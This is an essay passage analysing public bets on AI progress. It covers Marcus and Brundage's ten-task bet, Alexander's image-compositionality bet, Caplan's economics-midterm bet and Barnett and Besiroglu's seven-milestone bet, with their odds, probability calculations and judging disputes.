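The odds put only a lower limit on Marcus's confidence, so they do not mean he gave himself just a 10% chance of winning. He and Brundage added an update to prevent that misreading. They wrote that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and do not indicate a lack of confidence on Marcus's part, and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

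The odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than they would be in an ordinary bet, because neither he nor Marcus saves money by winning. Each pledged to donate his own stake whatever the outcome, and the winner will choose which charities receive the combined $22,000.

This pledge does not change the break-even probability if each of them would have made his donation anyway. Brundage would gain control of Marcus's $2,000 if he won and give up control of his own $20,000 if he lost, so he still needs a 91% chance. If he thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400. The ratio is the same, but a mistake costs him much less. If he liked both charities equally, he could offer far too generous odds and lose only some reputation.

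### How likely the tasks need to be

Brundage can win only if AI fails at no more than two of the ten tasks. Three of them, the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, require prize-quality work, so he needs AI to do at least one of these. One is enough if AI can do all seven other tasks, but he needs two if it can do six and all three if it can do five.

Suppose first that AI is certain to complete the other seven tasks, and that it has the same probability *q* of completing each prize task, independent of the others. Brundage then loses only if AI fails all three, which has probability (1 − *q*)³. He breaks even when this equals 1/11, which gives *q* ≈ 0.55. A better than even chance at each of the Pulitzer-caliber book, the screenplay and the discovery is a lot to expect within three years, and *q* would have to be higher still if any of the other seven tasks were uncertain.

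Even if AI has a 95% chance of doing each of the seven easier tasks, and all ten tasks are independent, it has only a 70% chance of doing all seven. If it fails at any of them, Brundage needs two prize tasks or even three.

| Chance of each of the other seven tasks | Chance each prize task needs for Brundage to break even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 55% |
| 95% | 73% |
| 90% | 86% |

The tasks are not independent, however. An improvement that made AI good at writing long, original books would probably make it better at writing screenplays too. The same people will also judge both, and if they are strict about what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber", they are likely to be equally strict about "Oscar-caliber".

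Brundage benefits less from having three prize tasks if their outcomes are correlated. If the three always succeeded or failed together, he would in effect have one chance, and each would need a 91% probability of success even with the other seven tasks certain. With a 50% chance that a common cause decides all three together and a 50% chance that they are independent, each would need about 82%, compared with 55% under full independence.

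Correlation among the other seven tasks helps him, since he usually needs all seven. If each has a 95% chance and they all succeed or fail together, the chance that all seven succeed rises from 70% to 95%. If the prize tasks are independent, each would then need about a 65% chance, instead of the 73% in the table.

If progress on all ten tasks followed a single trend in general ability, and AI mastered them in a fixed order of difficulty, whether Brundage won would depend only on whether AI mastered the eighth by the end of 2027. He would need to be 91% sure that it would. This is probably closer to how he thinks about the bet than ten separate estimates. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts every year, quotes a rough forecast Brundage made in 2025 of something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Anyone confident of that could reasonably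 expect AI to master most of the ten tasks at around the same time.

Other forecasters were less confident than Brundage. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17% on January 6, 2025, a week after the announcement, with 54 people forecasting. At those probabilities, Brundage would have lost about $16,000 on average in an ordinary bet on the same terms. If the other seven tasks were certain to be completed and the prize tasks were independent, his 17% chance of winning would imply only a 6% chance for each prize task.

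On the same page, forecasters were quite optimistic about some of the tasks. They put a 99% chance on AI reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance on AI converting arbitrary proofs by then. They also put a 96% chance on AI reaching more than two of the achievements on an earlier list by Marcus. These questions allow two more years than the bet, and people other than the bet's judges will resolve them. Even so, these odds suggest that forecasters favored Marcus mainly because of the prize tasks and the short deadline. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if he was wrong about much of what he expected AI to find hard.

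The forecast from January 2025 is also a poor guide to the odds in late 2026, because it predates nearly two years of progress and came from a small group. It is more useful as a record of what informed outsiders expected when Marcus and Brundage agreed on their terms.

### What the judges will have to decide

A panel of judges chosen jointly by Marcus and Brundage will settle the bet. The post names no judges, but Marcus said in a reply below it that he is not one of them. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide, so the result may not come until well into 2028. The terms include no fallback if the two men can't agree on a panel, whereas under the Turing test rules the Long Now Foundation would fill the empty seat.

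The judges have broad discretion, which they will need mainly because of a clause about feasibility. Brundage wins a task if AI could have done it by the end of 2027 at a modest cost (the post suggests about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task). The judges can therefore count a task as done even if no product exists, for example if no company has built a good obituary writer because there is little money in obituaries.

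The clause makes the bet a fairer test of what AI can do, but harder to settle. Using the full allowance on all ten tasks would take 100 weeks of work and cost $10 million, more than 450 times the $22,000 at stake. Nobody is likely to pay that much just to find out who won. The judges will probably have to rely on what companies, researchers and hobbyists have already done for other reasons, and then guess what a small team could have added.

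That guess is manageable for a legal brief but close to impossible for a Pulitzer-caliber book, because nobody can read a book that a team could have produced but didn't. Brundage probably needs real books, screenplays and discoveries for the prize tasks, whatever the clause allows.

The allowance of ten person-weeks also seems to conflict with the requirement of "little or no human involvement" in the prize tasks. The sensible reading is that people may spend the time setting up the system but may not help with the writing or the science. It is less clear whether they may choose among the results. With $1 million of computing, a system could write a great many novels and pick the best one itself, which would count as doing the job alone. But an editor who picks the one good novel out of 500 drafts has contributed a large part of what makes it good.

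Another clause forbids using a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks. Some tailoring is acceptable, because people also need to have seen films before they can write one, but nobody may build a system entirely for a single task. One reader suggested that a specialized program like AlphaFold, whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting protein structures, might pass the discovery task. AlphaFold would fail because its developers built it for one purpose and because they supplied the idea, chose the problem and designed the method. A general model that decided to build something like AlphaFold, and then built it, would be a much better candidate.

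Another reader complained that the terms were vague about repetition, since a single brief without invented cases could be a fluke. The complaint is valid. The word "reliably" appears only in the novel and code tasks, and only the proof task has a fixed number of trials. For the others, the judges will have to decide how many films, obituaries, games and briefs to test and how many failures to allow. Marcus would presumably want many trials and few failures. A fair rule would allow about as many mistakes as a competent person would make, which is more than zero for most of the tasks.

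### The six ordinary and expert tasks in 2026

On September 2, 2026, with sixteen months left, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He mentioned that machines still make things up and that the smartest people can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer, but he did not assess the ten tasks individually. Marcus is a party to the bet, not a judge, so his count is best read as a sign of how strictly he interprets the terms. He also counted tasks that AI had solved, while the judges will count tasks that were feasible.

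Marcus's record on these tasks is good so far. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published at the start of that year, he forecast that no single system would solve more than four of them in 2025, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. A September 2025 copy of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists a related question that still gave AI a 28% chance of solving more than four by the end of the year. Taylor marked his forecast correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but could not do any four of the ten.

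Taylor has no stake in the bet, so her "perhaps" is useful to weigh against Marcus's "approximately zero". She assessed AI at the end of 2025, and later models are more capable, so zero looks too low for late 2026 if the standard is an ordinary adult. Zero is easier to defend if a task counts only after someone has shown, over many trials, that AI does it reliably. Few people have reason to run such trials before the judges meet.

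**Novels and films.** The novel task is the one AI is most likely to be able to do already. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* gave AI a 96% chance of doing it by the end of 2029. Marcus had earlier predicted that it would not. One trader hesitated because a chatbot trained on study guides and term papers from the internet might answer questions about a famous novel without understanding it. The bet avoids this by requiring new novels and forbidding reviews. Testers would need to use books published after the model's training ended and write their own questions.

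The film task is harder, because the AI has to combine pictures, speech, music and timing over about two hours. It also has to know when to laugh, which testers could check by asking it to mark the funny moments and comparing these with an audience's laughter. It must leave spoilers out of its summary but be able to explain the plot twist when asked. Readers pointed out that some films confuse people too. One described a holiday argument in which several people who had seen a film five or six times still couldn't agree on a character's politics. Marcus replied that a great answer in such a case would be that it is hard to say, with considerations in each direction. A model that is good at presenting both sides could easily meet that generous standard.

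**Obituaries and legal briefs.** Both tasks depend mostly on whether AI can avoid making things up. The legal task is easier to check, because a program can look up every case in a database and remove any that do not exist. One reader suggested similar software for both tasks, to catch a model's errors before anyone saw the answer. The terms seem to permit this, since they allow some tailoring. But a brief that cites only real cases can still misrepresent them, and then it would not be cogent.

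An obituary is harder to check automatically because no database contains every fact about a person's life. But the task excludes only "obvious" hallucinations, and the AI may use sources, although the clumsy wording left one reader unsure whether it could. Matching the quality of a *New York Times* obituary may be the harder requirement, since those obituaries often rely on interviews with family and colleagues. The judges will have to decide whether an AI working only from published material can reach that standard.

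In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus described an experiment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that gives a reason to expect trouble here. Language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and often reached the same final ratings. But when evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. A writer who doesn't notice gaps in the evidence is likely to fill them with plausible inventions. The experiment tested ratings rather than long documents, though, and it doesn't rule out solving the problem with a system that forces the model to give a source for every claim.

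**Video games.** The AI needs to learn only the basics of each game, but it must be able to do so for "almost any" new game, so skill at one famous game would not be enough. A puzzle game with no time limit suits a model that stops to reason before each move, but in a racing game that model could crash because it reacted too slowly, even if it understood the game perfectly. The terms exclude physical tasks but do not mention speed. If the judges choose games from many genres, the task becomes partly a test of how fast a general model can see and act.

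**Code.** The main difficulty is the term "bug-free". Large programs by good human programmers usually contain bugs, and testing can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Human experts would fail the task if it were read literally, although it is supposed to require only an expert's ability. The judges could reasonably ask instead for code as reliable as a good professional's.

The figure of 10,000 lines is not a very good measure of difficulty either. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post noted that an operating system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging website, and that some programming languages express much more in each line than others. The code task is therefore much easier if Brundage can choose the program than if Marcus can. Taylor similarly gave the number of lines as an example of an irrelevant measure when she assessed a forecast by Dario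 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. She marked the forecast false in the relevant sense.

Depending on how strict the panel is, AI could pass most or all of these six tasks by the end of 2027, or fail several. Even if it passed all six, Brundage would still need two of the remaining four to win.

### The prize tasks and the proofs

He has the least basis for judging the book and screenplay tasks. The terms require work of Pulitzer or Oscar "caliber", so an AI need not win either prize. A reader proposed a blind test in which judges read unfamiliar works and try to tell which ones AI wrote, with the AI passing if they group its work with the award winners. The idea is sensible, but judges who know literature and film have probably read or seen most of the recent winners. The test might work with unpublished writing by authors who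 later won a prize, but that would be hard to obtain. The book task also requires both fiction and nonfiction, so one remarkable novel would not be enough.

*hurtling through 2026* offers some indirect evidence on long creative work. In August 2026, it checked a separate list of AI milestones, one of which required an AI to produce, from a one-paragraph prompt, either an excellent text adventure with at least ten hours of play or an excellent visual novel. Two AI models agreed that AI had clearly not met this yet. For an easier version, they cited visual novels on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most of these had involved much more human revision than a single prompt.

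The opinion of two AI models is weak evidence, and the work is a game rather than a book. The author's suspicion is more relevant to the bet. As AI gets better at writing, more books and scripts will be mostly written by AI, and it will be hard to establish how much people changed the text. A writer who wants credit for a novel may understate the AI's share, and a company that wants publicity may overstate it. The judges would need drafts and records that nobody is obliged to keep.

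Brundage has better prospects in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that language models had correctly solved some open problems by early 2026, and further results followed in the autumn. These results are relevant to the discovery and proof tasks but do not settle either.

For a mathematical result to satisfy the discovery task, the judges would first need to accept mathematics as science. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but "Nobel-caliber" describes a level of importance, so a reasonable panel could let a mathematical discovery count. The discovery would also have to be paradigm-shifting. A proof of a famous conjecture may only confirm what most mathematicians already believed. It shifts the paradigm if its methods or concepts change how mathematicians work, but this usually takes years to become clear, and judges meeting in early 2028 would be assessing results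 at most a couple of years old.

The other problem would be human involvement. Typing in an open problem and waiting for an answer is surely "little" involvement. Whether involvement was "little" is less clear when people chose problems that suited the model, noticed a promising line in a failed attempt and sent the model back to it, or sorted a few correct proofs from many wrong ones. Companies usually publish their successes in more detail than the work that led to them. To show that a mathematical result passes the discovery task, Brundage would need an account of what people did at every stage, preferably with the full record of the model's work.

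Marcus and his co-authors argue that success on individual tasks, including open problems in mathematics, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This argument would not help him much before the panel, because it concerns what a win for Brundage would mean, and the judges only have to decide whether he has won. The discovery task requires a discovery, whatever it shows about intelligence. Marcus has also already agreed that eight of these ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. That is consistent with his argument, since strong evidence can fall short of proof and the ten tasks cover far more ground than a typical benchmark.

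The proof task is closer to what the new systems can do. An AI that proves a theorem and writes the proof in a form that a computer can check has clearly learned a good deal of formal mathematics. But because it wrote the original argument, it could choose steps that were easy to formalize. In the bet, it would start with somebody else's paper, which may skip steps or contain small errors, and it would have to reconstruct what the author meant.

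A list of successes also leaves out failed attempts, which the 20-paper test would count. Even with a complete set of 20, a mathematician would have to check that each formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, because a computer can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the AI gets one of the 20 papers wrong, it fails the task, and it must then complete at least two of the three prize tasks for Brundage to win.

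## How were the bets on images, exams and benchmark lists settled?

Marcus and Brundage's bet on ten tasks may not be settled until 2028. Three smaller bets from 2022 and 2023 are much further along. The side that predicted slower progress lost a bet on image generators, conceded one on a list of benchmarks, and expects to lose one on economics exams.

### Alexander and Vitor on images

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. It made attractive pictures but often combined the parts wrongly. When he asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table under everything, he got most of the right shapes and colors in the wrong combinations. Researchers call the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole compositionality. Marcus regarded it as central to intelligence and thought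 AI would need fundamentally new methods to achieve it.

Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, perhaps within months. A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI. He saw the same weakness in language models, which he thought did well only with vague requests, such as poems. He also reminded Alexander that an earlier forecast of the size of language models had been far too high, and offered to bet.

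They bet $100 in June 2022, on terms that Alexander repeats in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, five prompts:

1. a woman in a library, in stained glass, and on her shoulder a raven that is holding a key in its mouth
2. a man in a factory, painted in oils, who is looking at a cat in a top hat
3. digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
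4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
5. pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each of five prompts, and would pass a prompt if at least one image was correct in every detail. Alexander would win if it passed three of the five. If the two men disagreed, Gwern, the writer who reviewed the Long Bets registry, would decide.

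These terms set a strict standard for detail but allow ten images per prompt. If each image is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the generator passes a prompt with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰. A generator that gets only one image in 15 right therefore has about an even chance of passing each prompt, which would have given Alexander about an even chance of winning the bet.

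In September 2022, Alexander tried to claim the money early, announcing in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts (the cat, the llama and the basketball). Another Google model, Parti, had passed two and produced a correct image for a third on the eleventh attempt. Stable Diffusion had passed none. Google had announced Imagen in May, so Alexander thought AI had probably reached the required level before he and Vitor made the bet.

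Imagen couldn't be used to draw people, so Alexander had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because he thought the generator would have drawn a good farmer if it hadn't had to draw a robot too. Many of his readers thought he was being too lenient. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge AI, asked his professional labelers to judge the pictures, and they accepted only the cat picture. The llama had something like a globe where the bell should have been. The robot didn't look much like a farmer, the building didn't look much like a cathedral, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

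| Date | Generator | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Chen's labelers | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen's labelers | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

Outsiders expected a faster result. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance that a generator would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023 at 90%. Alexander mentions prediction markets at 62%. When Chen's team checked in January 2024, DALL-E 3 passed with the cat and the farmer, but the raven still had no key and the llama had no bell on its tail. One picture showed a fox in lipstick, but the astronaut wasn't quite holding it. Some traders were furious with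 Chen. They had in effect been forecasting how strict he would be as well as how good the generators would get, and his strictness was probably harder to predict.

Judges also differed over Imagen 3 in late 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* generated only four images per prompt and counted four passes, with the stained-glass raven the only failure. Alexander looked at Imagen 3 pictures from December and counted three, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. Either count would have won him the bet, but he couldn't reach Chen for an independent opinion, and after his embarrassment in 2022 he let the bet run to its deadline.

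On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o passed all five prompts, each on its first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The only doubt was again the color of the basketball, which Gwern was willing to call red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. A generator that got half its images right would pass all five prompts on the first attempt only about 3% of the time, so 4o was probably well above the level the bet required. Alexander ended his post by asking Vitor for the $100, and there seems to be no public record of whether Vitor paid.

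Alexander reported the result without including a reaction from Vitor. The result counts against Vitor's forecast, because nobody could have drawn these scenes by June 2025 if doing so were as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor could still reply that he had written about "truly" solving the problem, and that five prompts were too few to show that anyone had.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming the specific bet, but rejected the suggestion that AI had now mastered compositionality. Alexander's last experiment gives this some support. He asked 4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a raven on its shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth, and a newspaper with a headline announcing his victory, and the result still contained mistakes. Alexander compared the generator to a person who has to remember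 a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove this and that the prompt remains available to the generator the whole time.

The failure fits his view better than it may seem. Suppose a generator gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will correctly draw a scene with four details 66% of the time, but a scene with ten details only 35% of the time. It will therefore fail more often on long prompts, even if there is no point at which understanding becomes necessary. A careful human illustrator does better because they can check the picture against the instructions and correct it.

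Image generators have improved since. Willison (2026), a programmer who uses a pelican riding a bicycle as an informal test of AI models, shared a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, with a police car chasing them. But one impressive picture is little evidence of how often the same generator fails.

The bet was a fairly good test of one disagreement, over whether errors of this kind would disappear with ordinary progress or last until somebody found a fundamentally new approach. Surge AI described it more narrowly, as a test of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that more data and computing will fix most errors without any deep change in the models. The terms don't quite test that, because they let Alexander use any generator, regardless of its design. ChatGPT 4o's generator differs from DALL-E 2 in design as well as size.

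### Caplan's midterms

Caplan had been disappointed by DALL-E too, after it failed to draw even simple panels for his next graphic novel. He suspected enthusiasts were showing only the best results. When Tabarrok assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students, he decided to test the claim with his fall 2022 labor economics midterm.

Caplan predicted that ChatGPT would get a C− on his midterm, the grade he normally gives students who repeat relevant slogans without much understanding. *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reports a score of 31 out of 100. The software impressed him only a little, mainly because it would try to answer almost anything.

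Within weeks, Caplan made an even-odds bet with Barnett on whether an AI would earn A's on at least five of six midterms by January 2029. Under the published terms, Caplan will owe $500 if he loses, but it is unclear whether he must also return the $500 that Barnett paid in advance. Presumably he must, or Barnett would gain nothing by winning.

Caplan argued mainly that new technologies nearly always disappoint. One reader of his announcement replied that anyone who reasons this way will always predict failure, be right at least 95% of the time, and miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore. The reader had a point, because a base rate is a sensible place to start but can't help anyone recognize an exception.

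OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and a reader, Collin Gray, gave it the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had graded a separate attempt as harshly as he could and also given it an A. He was not yet sure GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet, because the margin was small.

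| Subject of the question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labor | 4/10 | 6/10 |
| Paul Krugman's view of job losses from productivity growth | 2/10 | 10/10 |
| Licensing of mechanics and their wages | 0/10 | 3/10 |
| Steven Landsburg's view of who gains from open borders | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Credit markets and the decision to stay in school | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| IQ and the expected return to college | 3/10 | 8/10 |
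| Inflation and the minimum wage | 6/20 | 17/20 |
| Immigration and productivity | 7/20 | 15/20 |
| **Total** | **31/100** | **73/100** |

The disagreement was partly about whether language models reason or merely recite, and these scores gave some support to each side. GPT-4 earned full marks only on the two questions about what a particular economist had written. It did worst where it had to apply a basic idea to a new case. If the government licenses mechanics without improving their work, there will be fewer mechanics and the same demand for them, so their wages will rise. GPT-4 answered that customers might refuse to pay more, so wages might not rise. But its answer on the minimum wage, which also required reasoning about supply and demand, was almost perfect.

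The exam's format may have made reasoning harder. Students must call each statement true or false and then explain why. A commenter pointed out that a language model reasons in the text it writes, so a model that has to begin with "true" or "false" answers before it has done any reasoning. The commenter suggested asking for the relevant points first and the verdict last.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his answer key, because he had published it in his earlier post. Several knowledgeable friends told him that it could not have. To make sure, he then gave it the midterm for an entirely new course, which had no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, as Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

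On one question, GPT-4 had to weigh a pandemic policy that saves 800,000 years of life but lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. The policy stops being worthwhile above a population of 80 million, because the 1% loss then adds up to more than 800,000 years of life. GPT-4 worked this out and got full marks. The arithmetic is easy, but a model couldn't have copied the answer from one of Caplan's old exams, so the second midterm is much better evidence than the first that GPT-4 could reason, at least in short steps.

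GPT-4 lost most of its marks for leaving out a point that Caplan wanted or making one too cautiously. It lost five of 15 marks on whether an effective altruist, someone who tries to give money where it does the most good, should fund a universal basic income. GPT-4 wrote that such a program might not have the same impact as targeted help, which Caplan called a gross understatement. It also failed to mention that the real purpose of a basic income experiment, in his view, is to persuade believers that the policy is misguided. A reader complained that Caplan was taking off marks for political disagreement. The bet's appeals process may be useful for questions like this one.

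How well AI does in economics depends heavily on the exam. University of Melbourne's *ChatGPT aces Test of Understanding in College Economics* describes a study in which ChatGPT ranked in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics on a popular standardized test. By contrast, *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that on questions from final exams at the University of Rochester, ChatGPT got 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 got 4. A standardized test is more likely to resemble material a model has already seen. The bet covers only Caplan's exams, but the Rochester scores show that an A from him did not mean GPT-4 had mastered undergraduate economics.

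Caplan admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him and that AI really was the exception. He wouldn't have been surprised if AI had earned a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. Given those expectations, he had made a very good bet, because an AI with an independent 50% chance of an A on each exam would earn five or more A's only 11% of the time (7 cases in 64).

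After GPT-4's A, he put his chance of winning by luck at 10–15%. Those odds imply that an AI had about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. At the middle of his range, his expected loss was $375. He still declined to concede, and noted that high inflation was reducing the real value of whatever he would have to repay, although he and Barnett had adjusted the terms for expected inflation.

Caplan does not appear to have conceded or paid since, and he doesn't have to do either until 2029. A February 2025 copy of Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists a related market that put his chance of winning at 7%. If he loses, it might be his first loss. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) credits him with more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades, and Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was still open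 in October 2024.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

Less than a year before he bet against Caplan, Barnett had sided with the skeptics. In April 2022 someone posted a warning that there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated and worried that it might provoke hasty action. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a given date.

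| Milestone | Condition | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Average well above 80%, but hard to confirm for every subject |
| Training cost | One training run with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices | No public confirmation |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | Reached in 2024 |
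| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level problems on the first attempt, passing every test | Hard to confirm, because developers moved on to other benchmarks |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal, on questions not in the training data | Reached in 2025 |
| Dishwashing robot | Washes, unloads and stacks dishes with under 1% errors, in less than 120% of the human time | Apparently not reached |
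| Tesla's driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting those that a human prevented | Apparently not reached |

They offered even odds for January 1, 2026, and odds of 3:1 in their favor for January 1, 2030. Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, staking $1,500 against their $500.

Two out of seven is a low bar compared with the eight out of ten that Brundage needs. If the seven milestones were independent and equally likely, the even-odds bet would be fair when each had a 23% chance of occurring by 2026. For the 2030 bet, the figure is 34%. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore expect to lose even if they were right that each milestone was unlikely.

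The first readers disagreed widely about the list. One, who worked with robots, thought only the $1 billion training run would probably arrive by 2030, and not the benchmarks, the olympiad medal or the robot. That was much too pessimistic about mathematics. Another expected all seven items by 2024, which was much too optimistic about machines in the physical world.

Barnett began to doubt that he would win within three months of making the bet. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. He lowered his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even probabilities, so he no longer expected to make money on either bet.

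Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded the problems and read them, he found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. He also noticed that the 6.9% score came from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. He concluded that the benchmark was surprisingly easy rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and he moved his forecast for AGI by only a few years. One of his opponents disagreed and offered to replace MATH with something harder at the same odds. Barnett declined because he knew of no better benchmark and did not want to be careless again.

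Before conceding, he went through the whole list again and found fault with nearly all of it:

- **MMLU.** A model that guesses gets 25%, and scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years. A reader thought he was being too hard on himself, since untrained people average about 35% and experts about 90%.
- **Training cost.** The computing used in the largest runs had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that would have been enough.
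- **MATH.** He estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical insight.
- **APPS.** DeepMind's paper on its programming system AlphaCode had revealed that an incorrect program could pass all the tests.
- **Olympiad gold.** He now thought he had accepted an exaggerated account of how hard a gold medal is to win.
- **Tesla.** He had meant to set a human standard, but most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime.

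The robot was the only milestone he still thought he and Besiroglu had been fundamentally right about. In a comment on Manifold, he attributed the likely loss to his timelines being too long and to his failure to notice that he would lose if existing trends just continued.

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, although probably none of the seven milestones had clearly occurred. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but it could still have scored below 80% in several subjects. A reader suggested that a planned £900 million British supercomputer would soon meet the cost condition. Barnett replied that the condition applied to a single training run, and that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. He thought that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023. One of the takers accepted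 the early settlement, reserved the right to return the money if progress turned out to be slow, and later confirmed that both men had paid.

The concessions look right in hindsight. Models passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad, though *hurtling through 2026* notes that they all missed its sixth problem. Those two milestones were enough for Tomás B. to win before the deadline, however a strict judge would have ruled on MMLU, APPS or the cost of training. In the February 2025 copy, before the olympiad, Manifold's traders gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning on the original 2026 terms.

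The result's implications for AGI are less clear. After Barnett conceded, one reader argued that the bet had tested the warning in the original post, and that Barnett should now accept it and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. But the milestones could refute the warning more easily than confirm it. If AGI was close, most of them should have been met on the way to it, but they could also be met while AGI was still decades away.

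How much the result should change someone's mind depends on how easy the milestones were. Someone might have given the warning a 30% chance of being right, and been 95% sure that at least two milestones would be met if it was. If they thought there was only a 30% chance of that happening when the warning was wrong, the result should raise their confidence in the warning from 30% to 58%. If they agreed with Barnett that the list was weak, and put the chance of meeting two milestones anyway at 90%, their confidence should rise only to about 31%.

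Barnett chose benchmarks because he thought people with very different theories of AI could accept them as neutral. Some expected AI to do little for the economy until it suddenly improved itself, while others, including Barnett, expected it to spread gradually through one kind of work after another. Because both groups expected good benchmark scores along the way, the bet was easier to agree on, but its result could not show which theory was right.

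People argued more sharply about the physical milestones. Barnett wrote that he would be baffled if anyone thought AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes and cars couldn't drive themselves well. The person who wrote the original warning, and had by then retracted it, answered that an AI could become extremely good at software engineering with little improvement in its model of the physical world. Another reader said that an AGI might rule every country and still be unable to do the dishes.

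Events since then have been closer to what these critics described. Progress on mathematics and code came much faster than Barnett and Besiroglu expected, while the robot and car milestones were not reached. Barnett and Besiroglu were therefore right mainly about the two milestones that their critics considered least relevant to AGI. This makes the lack of a good dishwashing robot weak evidence that AGI is far away, though it doesn't show that the critics were right about AGI itself.

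Barnett changed his mind about the larger question, though by less than the reader wanted. Over about two years, he moved his median date for an AI that would radically transform the human condition from around 2070 to 2047. He kept it as late as 2047 because he thought regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the effects of very capable software. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a later debate in which Barnett argued for shorter timelines than his Epoch AI colleague Ege Erdil.

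## What have the bets on mathematics shown?

Barnett and Besiroglu's list included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for high-school students. A few months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had picked the same milestone for a bet about a much larger disagreement. Later bets were about mathematical research. Daniel Litt bet that AI would not be writing first-rate mathematics papers by 2030, and he expects to lose. He also bet that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he has lost that bet.

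### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for something to bet on

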